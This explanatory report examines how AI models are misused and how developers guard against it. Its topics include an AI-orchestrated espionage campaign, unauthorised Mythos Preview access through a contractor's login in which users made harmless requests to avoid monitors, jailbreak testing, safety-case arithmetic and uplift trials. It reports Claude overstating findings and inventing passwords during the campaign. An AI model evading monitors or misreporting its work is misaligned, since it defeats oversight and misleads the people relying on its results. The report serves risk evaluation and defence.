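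The percentage is hard to interpret because Anthropic does not explain how it counted the work. If it counted time, the human operator's share would be only 4% using the longest figures in that example, below the 10% to 20% that Anthropic reports for the campaign. If it counted important decisions, the human share could be much larger. The estimate may also omit the work of building the software that coordinated the attack. A high request rate is good evidence of automation, but ordinary hacking tools are also fast, and the group relied heavily on existing open-source ones.

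Claude also often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by reporting passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic calls this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Outsiders can't easily check the rest of the account, because the report doesn't identify the victims or include technical traces of the attack. Anthropic could see only the group's use of Claude, so it may have missed work that people did elsewhere.

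A state-backed group probably had skilled hackers already, so in this case the model mainly saved labour. The shortcut is bigger for less capable attackers. By September 2026, Anthropic had found the same way of working among every class of attacker it investigated, including individuals. One suspected ShinyHunters affiliate took login tokens for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

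These cases involved Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The company found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos, which have stronger safeguards or fewer users. This is encouraging, but it covers only misuse that Anthropic detected, and people who get past the strongest safeguards may also be the best at avoiding detection.

### Tiered access

Under tiered access, a provider gives different users different versions of a model or different safeguards. Defenders can then use a dangerous capability before the provider knows how to offer it safely to everyone.

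Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 to do this with Mythos Preview. It gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It also committed up to $100 million in usage credits for them. Axios reports that organisations spent two months lobbying for access, and that by early June Anthropic had extended it to more than 200 companies and governments.

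In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, Anthropic acknowledged that it did not have safeguards robust enough for a general release and that, to its knowledge, no other developer did either. The difficulty was making them both strong and precise. Fable 5's filters were a compromise that blocked widely enough to be strong but gave up some precision. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, as are Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

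Anthropic can also adjust the filters separately from the model. Its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) originally offered security professionals one level of access to some Opus and Sonnet models. Since 6 October, the program has had three tiers, all of which include Mythos 5.1 and have fewer blocks than ordinary access. Glasswing members move to the Specialized Access tier. Another option is to give people the model's results without direct access to it. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced that customers could use Mythos 5 through Claude Security, one of the company's products. A product built for a few defensive tasks gives a dishonest customer less freedom than an open-ended conversation.

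OpenAI has also limited access to some of its models. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* reports that OpenAI's models improved their score on capture-the-flag challenges from 27% in August 2025 to 76% that November, and that the company was preparing a trusted access programme. By June 2026, OpenAI was vetting security researchers and organisations for access to its more capable cyber models. It later released GPT-6 Cyber only to a small vetted group.

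The US government has also decided who gets access. In June 2026, Anthropic took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline days after their launch to comply with an order that barred foreign nationals from using them. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that on 26 June the government allowed a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers to use Mythos 5 again, and OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the administration had approved. OpenAI said this kind of approval process should not become the long-term default. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* describes uncertainty over the government's programme for trusted partners.

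Selecting users this way can leave out defenders who need help. A small hospital has fewer security staff than a bank and less chance of getting a model company's attention. The nationality rule also excluded defenders in allied countries. Adding more organisations would help these defenders, but it would also create more logins that someone could steal or share.

### The Mythos Preview incident

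That risk materialised on the day Anthropic announced Project Glasswing. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on 21 April that a handful of people in a private online forum had begun using Mythos Preview on 7 April and had used it regularly since. Its source, a person familiar with the matter, supplied screenshots and a live demonstration, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026).

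One member of the group worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. The group used that person's login and information from a data breach at Mercor, a company that recruits people to help train AI. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* says the group gave the model harmless tasks, such as building simple websites. The group reportedly avoided cyber work so that Anthropic wouldn't notice. The source also claimed the group could use other unreleased Anthropic models.

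Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments" and had found no indication that the activity had spread beyond the contractor or affected its own systems. *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* (Jungco) notes that nobody had publicly identified the contractor and that the full extent of the access was unclear. On 23 April, *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) still cited Bloomberg's report that the group had access.

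The group could send requests to the model and save the answers, but nobody took the weights, even though the headline calls this a leak. The model stayed on servers that Anthropic or its contractor controlled, so Anthropic could cut the group off, which it could not have done to a thief with the weights. Anthropic could also check any stored records to see what the group's members had asked. Temporary access can still do lasting damage, because an attacker who found a serious software flaw in those two weeks would still know about it after losing the login.

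David Lindner, head of information security at Contrast Security, told Fortune that thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access, which made a leak nearly inevitable. He also said China must already have breached the model, but his only evidence was how easily this group had got in. The incident exposes a weakness in monitoring software that looks only for harmful requests. It will not notice an intruder who makes harmless ones, so the provider also has to check whether the person using a login is the one it approved.

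### How testers measure safeguards

One measure of a safeguard's strength is how long skilled testers take to defeat it. A jailbreak is a way to make a model answer requests that its safeguards should block. Testers worry most about universal jailbreaks, which work on almost any question, because whoever finds one can reuse it and share it.

A test in which nobody succeeds is weaker evidence of a model's security than it seems. Suppose ten testers each spend 40 hours on a model without finding a jailbreak. If success is equally likely in every hour, this result is statistically compatible with one success every 133 hours. At that rate, ten thousand users who each tried for an hour would succeed about 75 times in total. Testers therefore have to keep working after a release, when far more people are looking for weaknesses.

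Testers need a set of requests that represents the whole route to harm, because a filter might block every question about one pathogen and miss those about another. They should also grade how useful each answer is, since a vague or incorrect one may give an attacker little help.

The last measure is how quickly the provider detects and repairs a failure. The few public figures come from incidents and are not directly comparable. Anthropic spent ten days tracing GTG-1002 after it detected the campaign. An attacker used the stolen API key for about three weeks, and the Mythos Preview group had access for at least two weeks. A repair helps only if the provider makes it before the attacker finishes, so a delay that is acceptable in biology can be far too long in cybersecurity.

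### From testers' effort to an estimate of risk

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of safety case for misuse. A developer can argue either that the model can't give dangerous help or that safeguards would prevent people from getting it. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through the second kind for a hypothetical developer.

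The developer wants to show that its model adds less than a chosen amount, T, of expected harm each year. The people of concern are novices with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. An attempt counts only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it.

Experts first write a representative set of harmful requests. Paid testers try to get useful answers to them, and the developer records how many requests each tester completes over time. Real bans would constantly interrupt the work, so the developer simulates them. A second team measures how long it takes to get a new account, and the developer adds that time to a tester's total whenever it would have banned them. If a tester spent 10 hours on a set of requests and would have been banned three times, with each new account taking 5 hours to get, the developer would record 25 hours.

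The next step estimates how much this extra time reduces the chance of harm. Suppose a novice needs r answers and can use Q of them a day. Without safeguards, this takes r/Q days. If evading the safeguards takes another E(r) days, then

p_safe(r/Q + E(r)) = p_open(r/Q)

where p_open(t) is the chance of success after t days with an unprotected model, and p_safe(t) is the chance with safeguards. For example, a novice who needs 60 answers at five a day would take 12 days. If evasion takes another 12, the novice has the same chance of success on day 24 as they would have had on day 12 without safeguards.

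Many people would give up before then. The yearly risk is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts a year, D is the expected damage from a success, and f(t) describes how long people are willing to keep trying. The developer calculates R with the safeguarded model and subtracts R without any model. The difference is the marginal risk, which has to stay below T.

The following invented example assumes ten attempts a year and safeguards that double the time every task takes.

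| Time the person will spend | Share of attempts | Chance without the model | Chance with no safeguards | Chance with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 70% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 8 weeks | 20% | 0.1% | 5% | 1% |
| 16 weeks | 10% | 1% | 10% | 5% |
| Expected successes a year | | 0.012 | 0.27 | 0.07 |

Safeguards cut the number of expected successes the model adds each year from about 0.258 to 0.058, a reduction of more than three-quarters. Most of that reduction comes from people who would have tried for four or eight weeks. The most patient group still has a 5% chance of success and accounts for most of the remaining risk.

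The developer keeps testing after the model's release and lets its testers search for jailbreaks online or buy them. If the estimate is heading above T, the developer has one month to repair the safeguards or restrict access. Clymer and colleagues simulated the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak and found that the risk took three months to pass the threshold, because novices still needed time to complete an attempt. A one-month response was therefore fast enough with the values chosen for the simulation.

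### Do the assumptions hold?

Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. They accept that some of its six assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can compensate by choosing cautious values. Cautious values compensate for some assumptions better than others.

The model assumes a fixed number of attempts, but a more capable assistant might encourage more people to try. If the safeguarded model in the example increased attempts from 10 to 20 a year, it would add 0.128 expected successes instead of 0.058. The model also treats attempts as independent, but one person can publish a jailbreak and spare everyone else the effort of finding it. The simulation covers this only if the developer notices the jailbreak soon enough to use the one-month repair period.

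Another assumption is that success takes at least two weeks. This is plausible for a novice trying to make a biological weapon but much less so for a cyberattack. In one case Anthropic describes, attackers went from first access to bulk theft of an enterprise software company's data in hours. Clymer and colleagues recognise that a month is too slow for such threats and leave them as an open problem.

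The model assumes that novices make a fixed number of requests a day and would gain nothing from making more. That may be true of someone doing laboratory work by hand, but GTG-1002's software made several requests a second. The model also assumes that people ask the same questions, in the same order, as they would without safeguards. They might instead take the blocked questions to an open-weight AI model and use the hosted one for everything else. The safeguards would then delay them less than the testers' results suggest.

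The remaining assumption, that the assistant affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes, could make the estimate too high or too low. It leaves out people who give up because they fear a report to the police, so the safeguards may prevent more harm than the model predicts. It also leaves out people who keep going because the assistant gives them confidence.

The choice of testers adds further uncertainty. Testers should be more skilled than the novices they represent, which makes the estimate cautious. But they can't break the law by stealing an API key to find out how much time it would save, so the developer has to ask experts to estimate this. A ban could set back an attacker with a stolen key much less than the separate test suggests.

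The argument also applies only to novices who use the version with the tested safeguards. A developer would need a separate argument for skilled attackers such as GTG-1002, and another for versions that staff, contractors and outside assessors can use. The Mythos Preview group gained access through a contractor, so testing the public service would not have revealed the weakness the group used.

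## Testing what users can achieve with a model

Access to a model helps an attacker only if the model can do something dangerous and the attacker can use that ability. Evaluators test these conditions separately. They push a model to find the most it can do, and they run trials to measure how much better people perform with it than without it. The results can differ widely. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. But METR (2026) points out that it remained unclear whether a novice could use such a system to do laboratory work they couldn't otherwise do.

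### Getting more from a finished model

Good elicitation can raise a model's performance a lot without another pretraining run. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) divides the techniques into five types. A tester can give the model tools, such as a web browser or a calculator. A tester can also improve the prompt, for example by including solved examples or telling the model to reason step by step. Scaffolding is software that organises a long task, for instance by passing parts of it to other copies of the model and saving notes. The last two types are generating many answers and choosing the best one, and fine-tuning the model on better data. Some of these techniques need no fine-tuning, and for those that do, the fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in the original training.

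To compare the techniques, Davidson and colleagues estimated the compute-equivalent gain of each one. This is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to give the same improvement. If developers trained a model with compute C, and would have needed compute C′ to reach the improved score without the technique, then

gain = C′ / C

In one example, researchers trained a second model to check every step of a mathematical solution instead of only the final answer. This raised the score by 8 percentage points. A model trained with about 200 times as much compute scored 20 points higher. If scores rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, the better checking improved the score as much as multiplying training compute by 200^(8/20), or about 8.

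| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Fine-tuning, as a share of original training | Cost of each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching a model to use a web browser | Over 13 on a question-answering test | About 0.01% | Unchanged |
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
| Scaffolding that lets the model plan and retry | Over 10 on a coding test | None | About 80 times |
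| Choosing the best of 100 answers with a second model | Over 26 on a mathematics test | About 0.05% | 200 times |
| Fine-tuning on a larger model's explanations | About 10 on a range of tests | About 2.5% | Unchanged |

Most of the techniques in the survey had a gain above 5. On a test of the tasks a technique improves, a model from a $100 million training run could therefore match one from a $500 million run after less than $1 million of fine-tuning. A rule that applies only to large training runs would not cover this kind of improvement.

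The individual figures are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and many of their estimates are only lower bounds. The inventors of a technique also tend to report the tests on which it does well. Where extra training barely improves a score, even a technique with a modest effect appears equivalent to a huge increase in training compute. For one mathematics result, the estimated increase was 1.2 million-fold, which Davidson and colleagues considered implausible. The gains from several techniques also can't simply be multiplied together, because one technique may fix mistakes that another has already removed.

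The survey describes the models of 2023, and developers have since built many of these methods into their products. Reasoning models, for example, already work through a problem at length without being prompted to. Adding the 2023 gains to a current model's score would count some of them twice.

### More computation for each task

With today's models, evaluators pay more attention to how much computation the model can use on each task. A model with a larger token budget can make one long attempt, with time to explore and correct mistakes, or several shorter attempts, any of which might succeed. AISI's *More compute, more capability* therefore argues that a model's capability is a curve showing how performance changes with the computation allowed, rather than a single level.

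A test's token budget can determine whether it detects a capability. Kimi K3 completed an attack on a simulated company network once in ten attempts, but no model that AISI tested could finish the attack with a budget below 30 million tokens. A test that stopped at 10 million would have recorded zero for every model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a version of Mythos Preview finished in six of ten attempts with up to 100 million tokens. AISI expected performance to keep improving with larger budgets.

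When testers lower the token limit, they miss successes on the longest tasks first. AISI estimates that a task a person could finish in a minute takes an AI agent thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions, and a week's work takes billions. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that about 8% of its shorter cyber tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An ordinary criminal could easily afford this, since an attempt with up to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60.

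Older models gained less from large token budgets because they lost track of their work or could not recover from errors. AISI and Irregular found that this began to change with the models released in November 2025, which could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators typically allowed. A limit that was adequate for an older model may therefore understate what a newer one can do and make progress look slower than it is. AISI measures progress by the length of the tasks that a model completes 80% of the time, based on how long they take a human. For the best current models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increases this length from about 2 hours to 14 and makes the past year's trend about 60% steeper.

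The 14-hour figure is less certain than the direction of the change. In May 2026, the longest task in AISI's set took an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks took eight hours or more. Unless AISI has since added longer tasks, the figure comes from extending a fitted curve beyond the longest task.

AISI also found that each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. It illustrates this with a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points for each of about 4.6 doublings. At the same rate, 100 million tokens would give about 35%, and another five points would take 200 million. Each further gain of that size would require doubling the budget again.

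The gains may also shrink faster than this rule implies. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested four AI agent systems with up to 100 million tokens and found that their solutions kept improving, but by less and less. After a certain point, starting a new attempt was a better use of tokens than continuing an old one. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) tested ten leading models and found that longer attempts reached a plateau. Repeated attempts gave limited help because the models often failed to identify which of their answers was right.

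These findings may differ because some work is easier to check. An exploit either runs or fails, so the model gets immediate feedback on whether to try something else. AISI saw the largest gains in easily checked areas such as code and mathematics, while every model it tested on a healthcare benchmark stopped improving within its usual budget. More computation is therefore a particular concern in cybersecurity, and would probably help less with an experiment that takes two weeks to produce a result.

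### Weak tests and safety margins

A test with weak elicitation understates the risk because an attacker may try harder than the tester did. Suppose a developer will add stronger safeguards once a model completes 20% of a set of dangerous tasks. In AISI's illustration, the model would fall below that threshold with a budget of 2 million tokens but exceed it with 50 million. If the developer tested only with the smaller budget, an attacker with the larger one could use capabilities that the test had missed.

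The model can also change after the test. AISI tested one version of Mythos Preview and later received another, which became the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated networks. Both versions had the same name, and a safety report written about the earlier one would not have reflected the change.

Evaluators can reduce these errors by giving the model good tools, repeating each task, raising the budget until the results level off, and publishing the limits they used. They can also calculate the cost per success, a measure Irregular proposed, by dividing the cost of all attempts by the number that succeed. Suppose a $10 attempt succeeds 2% of the time, a $40 attempt 20%, and a $100 attempt 25%. The costs per success are $500, $200 and $400. AISI and Irregular also found in real tests that the cost per success falls and then rises as the budget grows, because attempts with very small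 budgets rarely succeed and very large budgets waste money on attempts that have already gone wrong. The lowest cost per success gives some idea of which attackers could afford the attack.

Even a thorough test covers only the techniques that exist at the time. Davidson and colleagues therefore suggest a safety buffer: activating protective measures before a model reaches the level the developer considers dangerous. They cite Anthropic's 2023 approach, which counted a task as passed if the model succeeded just 10% of the time and treated the threshold as met once the model passed half of the tasks.

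Evaluators can also use compute-equivalent gain to choose the margin. If they expect new techniques to provide a gain of g before the next test, a model trained with compute C could by then perform like one trained with g × C. With g = 5, a developer who thinks models become dangerous at the level of a $500 million training run should have safeguards ready at the level of a $100 million run. The gain varies so much between tasks that a margin based on the average could be far too small for a particular dangerous skill, but a margin wide enough for every skill would restrict many harmless models.

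The right margin also depends on how the developer releases the model. A provider can retest a hosted model when someone invents a better technique, but the margin for published weights has to cover any technique people invent for as long as the weights are in use.

### How an uplift trial works

Strong elicitation shows what an expert team can get from a model, but a beginner may ask the wrong questions or fail to notice a wrong answer. An uplift trial measures how much access to a model changes what people can do. Researchers recruit participants who resemble the actor they are worried about, then randomly assign them to use either a model and the internet or only the internet. The second group, the control group, shows how much participants can manage with a search engine. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, so a large difference in results probably comes from the model.

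Researchers then choose a task and an outcome. Written tests are the easiest to run and have produced the largest effects. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with models did better on computer-based biology tasks than novices with only the internet, and also outperformed experts. In another study, cited by CSIS, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so this doesn't mean that 4.7 times as many people succeeded. If 10% had succeeded with the internet alone, about 34% would have succeeded with a model.

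Researchers should also decide in advance what would count as meaningful uplift, or they could pick whichever result suits them. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) sets out such criteria for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and applies them in a large study by Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights. Participants had some relevant education but no completed degree in the field. One group wrote attack plans with only public tools, another used a model from the start, and a third began without the model and then used it to revise their plans. This design let the researchers measure how much the model helped people create a plan separately from how much it helped them improve one. Experts graded the plans without knowing which group had written them.

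The graders sometimes rated the model's instructions as highly as an expert teacher's, but the study confirmed meaningful uplift only for radiological weapons. Grading only the instructions would have suggested a much broader danger. Participants wrote plans but did not carry them out, so the study did not measure how many would have failed in practice.

A trial also needs enough participants to have adequate statistical power, which is the chance of detecting an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Gupta and colleagues describe an earlier RAND study of biological attack planning, which used models from the summer of 2023 and found no significant difference in the quality of the plans. But the study had only 15 teams, so it could easily have missed a real effect.

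### Novices in a physical laboratory

The largest published trial of hands-on biology took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without their safety filters, so the trial did not test safeguards.

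Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together modelled making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no protocols and no teacher. Before the trial began, the researchers registered their main outcome as completion of the three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

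| Outcome | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Grew cells successfully, among regular attenders | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The difference in the main outcome could easily have been due to chance. The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with models seriously hindering users or more than doubling their success rate.

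The group with models showed the most promising results in growing cells, where its members succeeded about six days sooner than the other group. The difference was statistically significant only among people who attended at least 35 sessions. That result calls for some caution because testing several tasks makes a chance finding more likely, and excluding people who stopped attending can undo the balance that random assignment created.

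The researchers had expected far more than nine completions. They planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would finish. At the internet group's actual completion rate of 6.6%, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing, which would have raised completion to about 12%. It had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds, which would have raised completion to about 17%.

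Hong and colleagues therefore combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model that they chose after the trial. It estimated that access to AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability of any benefit. Participants with AI also got further through the work, and more of them reached 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

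### What the trial supports

The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not make novices reliably competent in a laboratory, since more than nine in ten failed to complete the core tasks, with or without a model. The results also make a very large average effect unlikely. But they don't show that the models gave no help, because the most plausible estimate is a modest benefit, which the trial was too small to confirm.

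A modest benefit can matter more over a whole route, because the chances of success at each step multiply. If a model made success 1.42 times as likely on each of three independent tasks, success on all three would be about 2.9 times as likely. The trial can neither confirm nor rule out such an effect.

Some conditions made the work easier than it would be for a real attacker, who would have to find materials and set up a laboratory without attracting attention. But participants also could not study at home or ask anyone for help, and had only eight weeks, which made the work harder. The result also provides little evidence about trained biologists, who can ask better questions and recognise a bad answer.

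Many participants did not use the models fully. Four in ten never uploaded an image, although the models could have examined photographs of their work, and both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model. Heavier use did not predict success at growing cells. Hong and colleagues say their result should not be treated as a worst-case estimate, since users will become more skilled and developers will build better tools.

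It is also hard to say how much the uplift found in a trial would change the risk of a real outbreak. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters expected that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future repeat of the trial found fivefold uplift. This is only a judgement, and forecasters had been too optimistic about the novices in the original trial, predicting completion rates of 27% with models and 12% without.

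### What newer models might change

The novices in the trial may have failed for reasons other than a lack of hands-on skill, so the trial may not show that the need for such skill protects against misuse. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) re-examined the participants' conversations and notebooks for SecureBio and RAND in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* They focused on the DNA task, which began with choosing materials, a step that a model could have worked out on a computer.

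The original analysis counted 56 participants in the model group as requesting the right materials. Only 12 completed the task, which gave a success rate of 21% for the hands-on part. But many of the 56 had requested several materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used the right materials and method in their last attempt, which raises the success rate to 41%. The true rate for everyone could be lower, because people who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory.

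Much of the failure therefore came from bad advice, which better models can correct. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. They expect future trials to find more uplift. Their prediction is reasonable, but correct answers to old questions don't show that a novice could complete the work with a model's help, and nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models.

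Current models still struggle with some laboratory decisions. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records from 20 real decisions in drug discovery and genomics and asked what to do next. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the grading criteria. When given a one-sentence hint, the models showed that they had much of the missing knowledge, so better elicitation might raise the score. The criteria were based on what the laboratory had decided, which may not have been the only sensible choice.

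Laboratory robots could reduce the need for manual skill. *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) describes how GPT-5 designed experiments for an automated laboratory run by Ginkgo Bioworks. Over six months and more than 36,000 experiments, the project cut the cost of making a protein from $698 a gram to $422. People chose the goal, set the limits and improved some of the ingredients. A malicious user would also need access to such a laboratory, and its owner could check the customer and the order.

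### Why cyber attack is different

A person planning a biological attack has to do physical work to act on a model's advice, while in a cyberattack the model can do much of the work itself and retry within seconds when something fails.

Early trials with people did not show this difference. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a randomised trial with 157 participants, held between September 2025 and January 2026. Half had AI tools, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and the researchers found limited evidence of uplift. Participants almost never solved the harder challenges, even with a chatbot and eight hours.

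RAND then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, which can run commands itself, using Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that it solved every challenge, each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no meaningful cyber knowledge, and people stepped in only to restart stalled processes.

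The second study had no human participants or control group, so it isn't an uplift trial. It also used newer models and ran them as agents instead of chatbots, so it can't show which change had more effect. This makes little difference to someone looking for a shortcut. When a model can complete the whole task, a user who can install it gets nearly all of its ability, so a test of the model alone is a fair guide to what a novice could do. Evaluators still need trials with people in biology.

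*AgentCyberRange* (2026), which tested agents on more realistic networks, calls the agents "far from reliable end-to-end attackers". They missed hidden weaknesses, their results varied widely between attempts, and they left warning signs that defenders could notice. An attacker may also need to get into the network first, or turn stolen data into money.

Defenders can use the same models as attackers, but may not benefit as much from larger budgets. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that larger budgets improved results on an offensive benchmark but made no meaningful difference on a defensive one. It used only one benchmark of each kind, so this result could reflect the choice of benchmarks more than a general advantage for attackers.

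Sperisen and colleagues want future evaluations to include people who actively defend the network, since models now solve many of the simpler challenges. Such tests cost more and are harder to build. Their results would depend on the skill of the defenders, so a model that failed against a bank's security team might still succeed against a small company with nobody monitoring its network.

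## How the barriers work together, and where views differ

The five routes to a dangerous capability suit different actors, and only the hosted model leaves the provider much control afterwards.

| Route | What the actor gains | Who can use it | What it still requires | Can anyone undo it? | Main barrier | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning the methods | A cheaper training run | Rival developers and well-equipped states | Chips, data, engineers and a full run | No | Few people knowing each secret; limited access to chips | Fair on how secrets leak, weak on how much time a leak saves |
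| Stealing the weights | A whole model, free of filters and monitoring | States, and perhaps crime syndicates or insiders | Chips and engineers | No | Weight security | Fair on methods of attack, weak on how often theft succeeds |
| Downloading open weights | A whole model that the actor can alter | Anyone who can rent or buy chips | Chips, and some skill to alter the model | No | The developer's choice not to publish; filtered training data | Good for cyber, thin for biology |
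| Training on outputs | Some of the teacher's skills | Companies that already train models | A base model, chips and engineers | The provider can stop the collecting but not recover the answers | Account checks and hidden reasoning | Fair that it happens, weak on how much it adds |
| Using a hosted model | Answers, within the limits of the safeguards | Anyone with a login | An account, or someone else's | The provider can end access but not recover the answers | Filters, monitoring and vetting | Good for cyber, mostly from providers; thin for biology |

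The routes also feed one another, because a company that learns a rival's methods or trains on its answers may publish the resulting model.

### Moving to the next route

When a barrier closes an actor's fastest route to a capability, the actor can take the next fastest, so the barrier delays them only by the extra time that route takes. Suppose a criminal group wanted Mythos Preview's skill at developing exploits in April 2026 but had no approved login. Even if Mythos Preview's weights were perfectly secure, the group could have downloaded GLM-5.3, which nearly matched that skill, about four months later.

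The security was still useful. A leak in April would have removed the four months for everyone, including the defenders who were using the time to fix software. GLM-5.3 also remained further behind at long attacks, so protecting the weights kept that ability from the group for longer.

Closing one route makes closing the next more valuable, so a government that restricted open release but ignored security would get less delay than it expected.

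Changing routes takes time and can also leave an actor with weaker tools. Someone who switches from a hosted model to an open-weight one escapes monitoring but ends up with a model several months behind in capability.

### Barriers that cover several routes

| Barrier | Routes it slows | What it leaves open | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering the training data | Theft, open release, hosted use and distillation of that model | Other developers' unfiltered models | Every developer near the frontier |
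| Weight security | Theft | All the other routes | The developer, with state help at the highest level |
| Account checks and monitoring | Hosted use and distillation | Theft and open release | Providers, preferably sharing information |
| Controls on chips | Independent training and large-scale distillation | Running a downloaded model on a few chips | Governments |
| Delaying open release | Open release | All the other routes | Every developer that could publish a similar model |
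| Screening DNA orders | All routes to some biological attacks | Other kinds of attack | DNA companies and governments |
| Faster software updates | All routes to attacks on known flaws | Attacks on unknown flaws | Software makers and their customers |

Data filtering covers more routes than any other barrier a developer can build into a model, because it changes what is in the weights. But the filtering of Kimi K3.1 Pro showed that one company's restraint can achieve little when a stronger open-weight model is available. Screening and software updates avoid this problem because they work regardless of how the attacker got help.

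If one developer paused to build protections while others carried on with weak ones, the least careful developers would set the pace. Anthropic calls this a collective action problem. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Dario Amodei estimates leading US companies are often only a few months apart and Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind US ones. On those figures, a US company that withheld a capability on its own would delay it by a few months at most.

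Some barriers also require governments to cooperate. Since 2019, the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have brought American and Chinese specialists together to discuss AI and national security. The essays in Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors* explore whether the two countries could coordinate against misuse by non-state groups. Unlike in most of their technological rivalry, the two countries have a common interest here, because a terrorist group with a dangerous model could threaten either of them.

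### What developers promise at each threshold

Developers' safety frameworks tie each capability threshold to safeguards for the model's users and security for its weights. Anthropic's current policy (version 3.4, effective 8 July 2026) separates what the company plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry.

The lower threshold in biology and chemistry covers models that could help people with basic training. Once a model reaches it, Anthropic plans to keep filters at least as strong as its first ones, control which trusted users can bypass them, and pay outsiders who find jailbreaks. The recommendation for the industry is that a developer make a strong argument that neither its product nor stolen weights would make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe.

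At the higher threshold, for novel weapons, Anthropic's recommendation extends to well-funded groups and would probably require security close to RAND's SL4. Under its own, more modest plan, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as the existing ones, applied to more kinds of use, and advice to policymakers on detecting the most worrying threats. Anthropic could keep this promise and still fall well short of its recommendation, because it did not design its 2025 security standard to stop a state that targets the company.

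The two lists date from February 2026. Until then, Anthropic had promised to bring its own models' risk down to an acceptable level whatever its rivals did. Some of its commitments now apply only when it can be confident that competitors are doing the same. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), argues that a company should be honest about its constraints rather than make promises it won't keep. But it also notes that the new public reports still rely largely on Anthropic's own account, and warns that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

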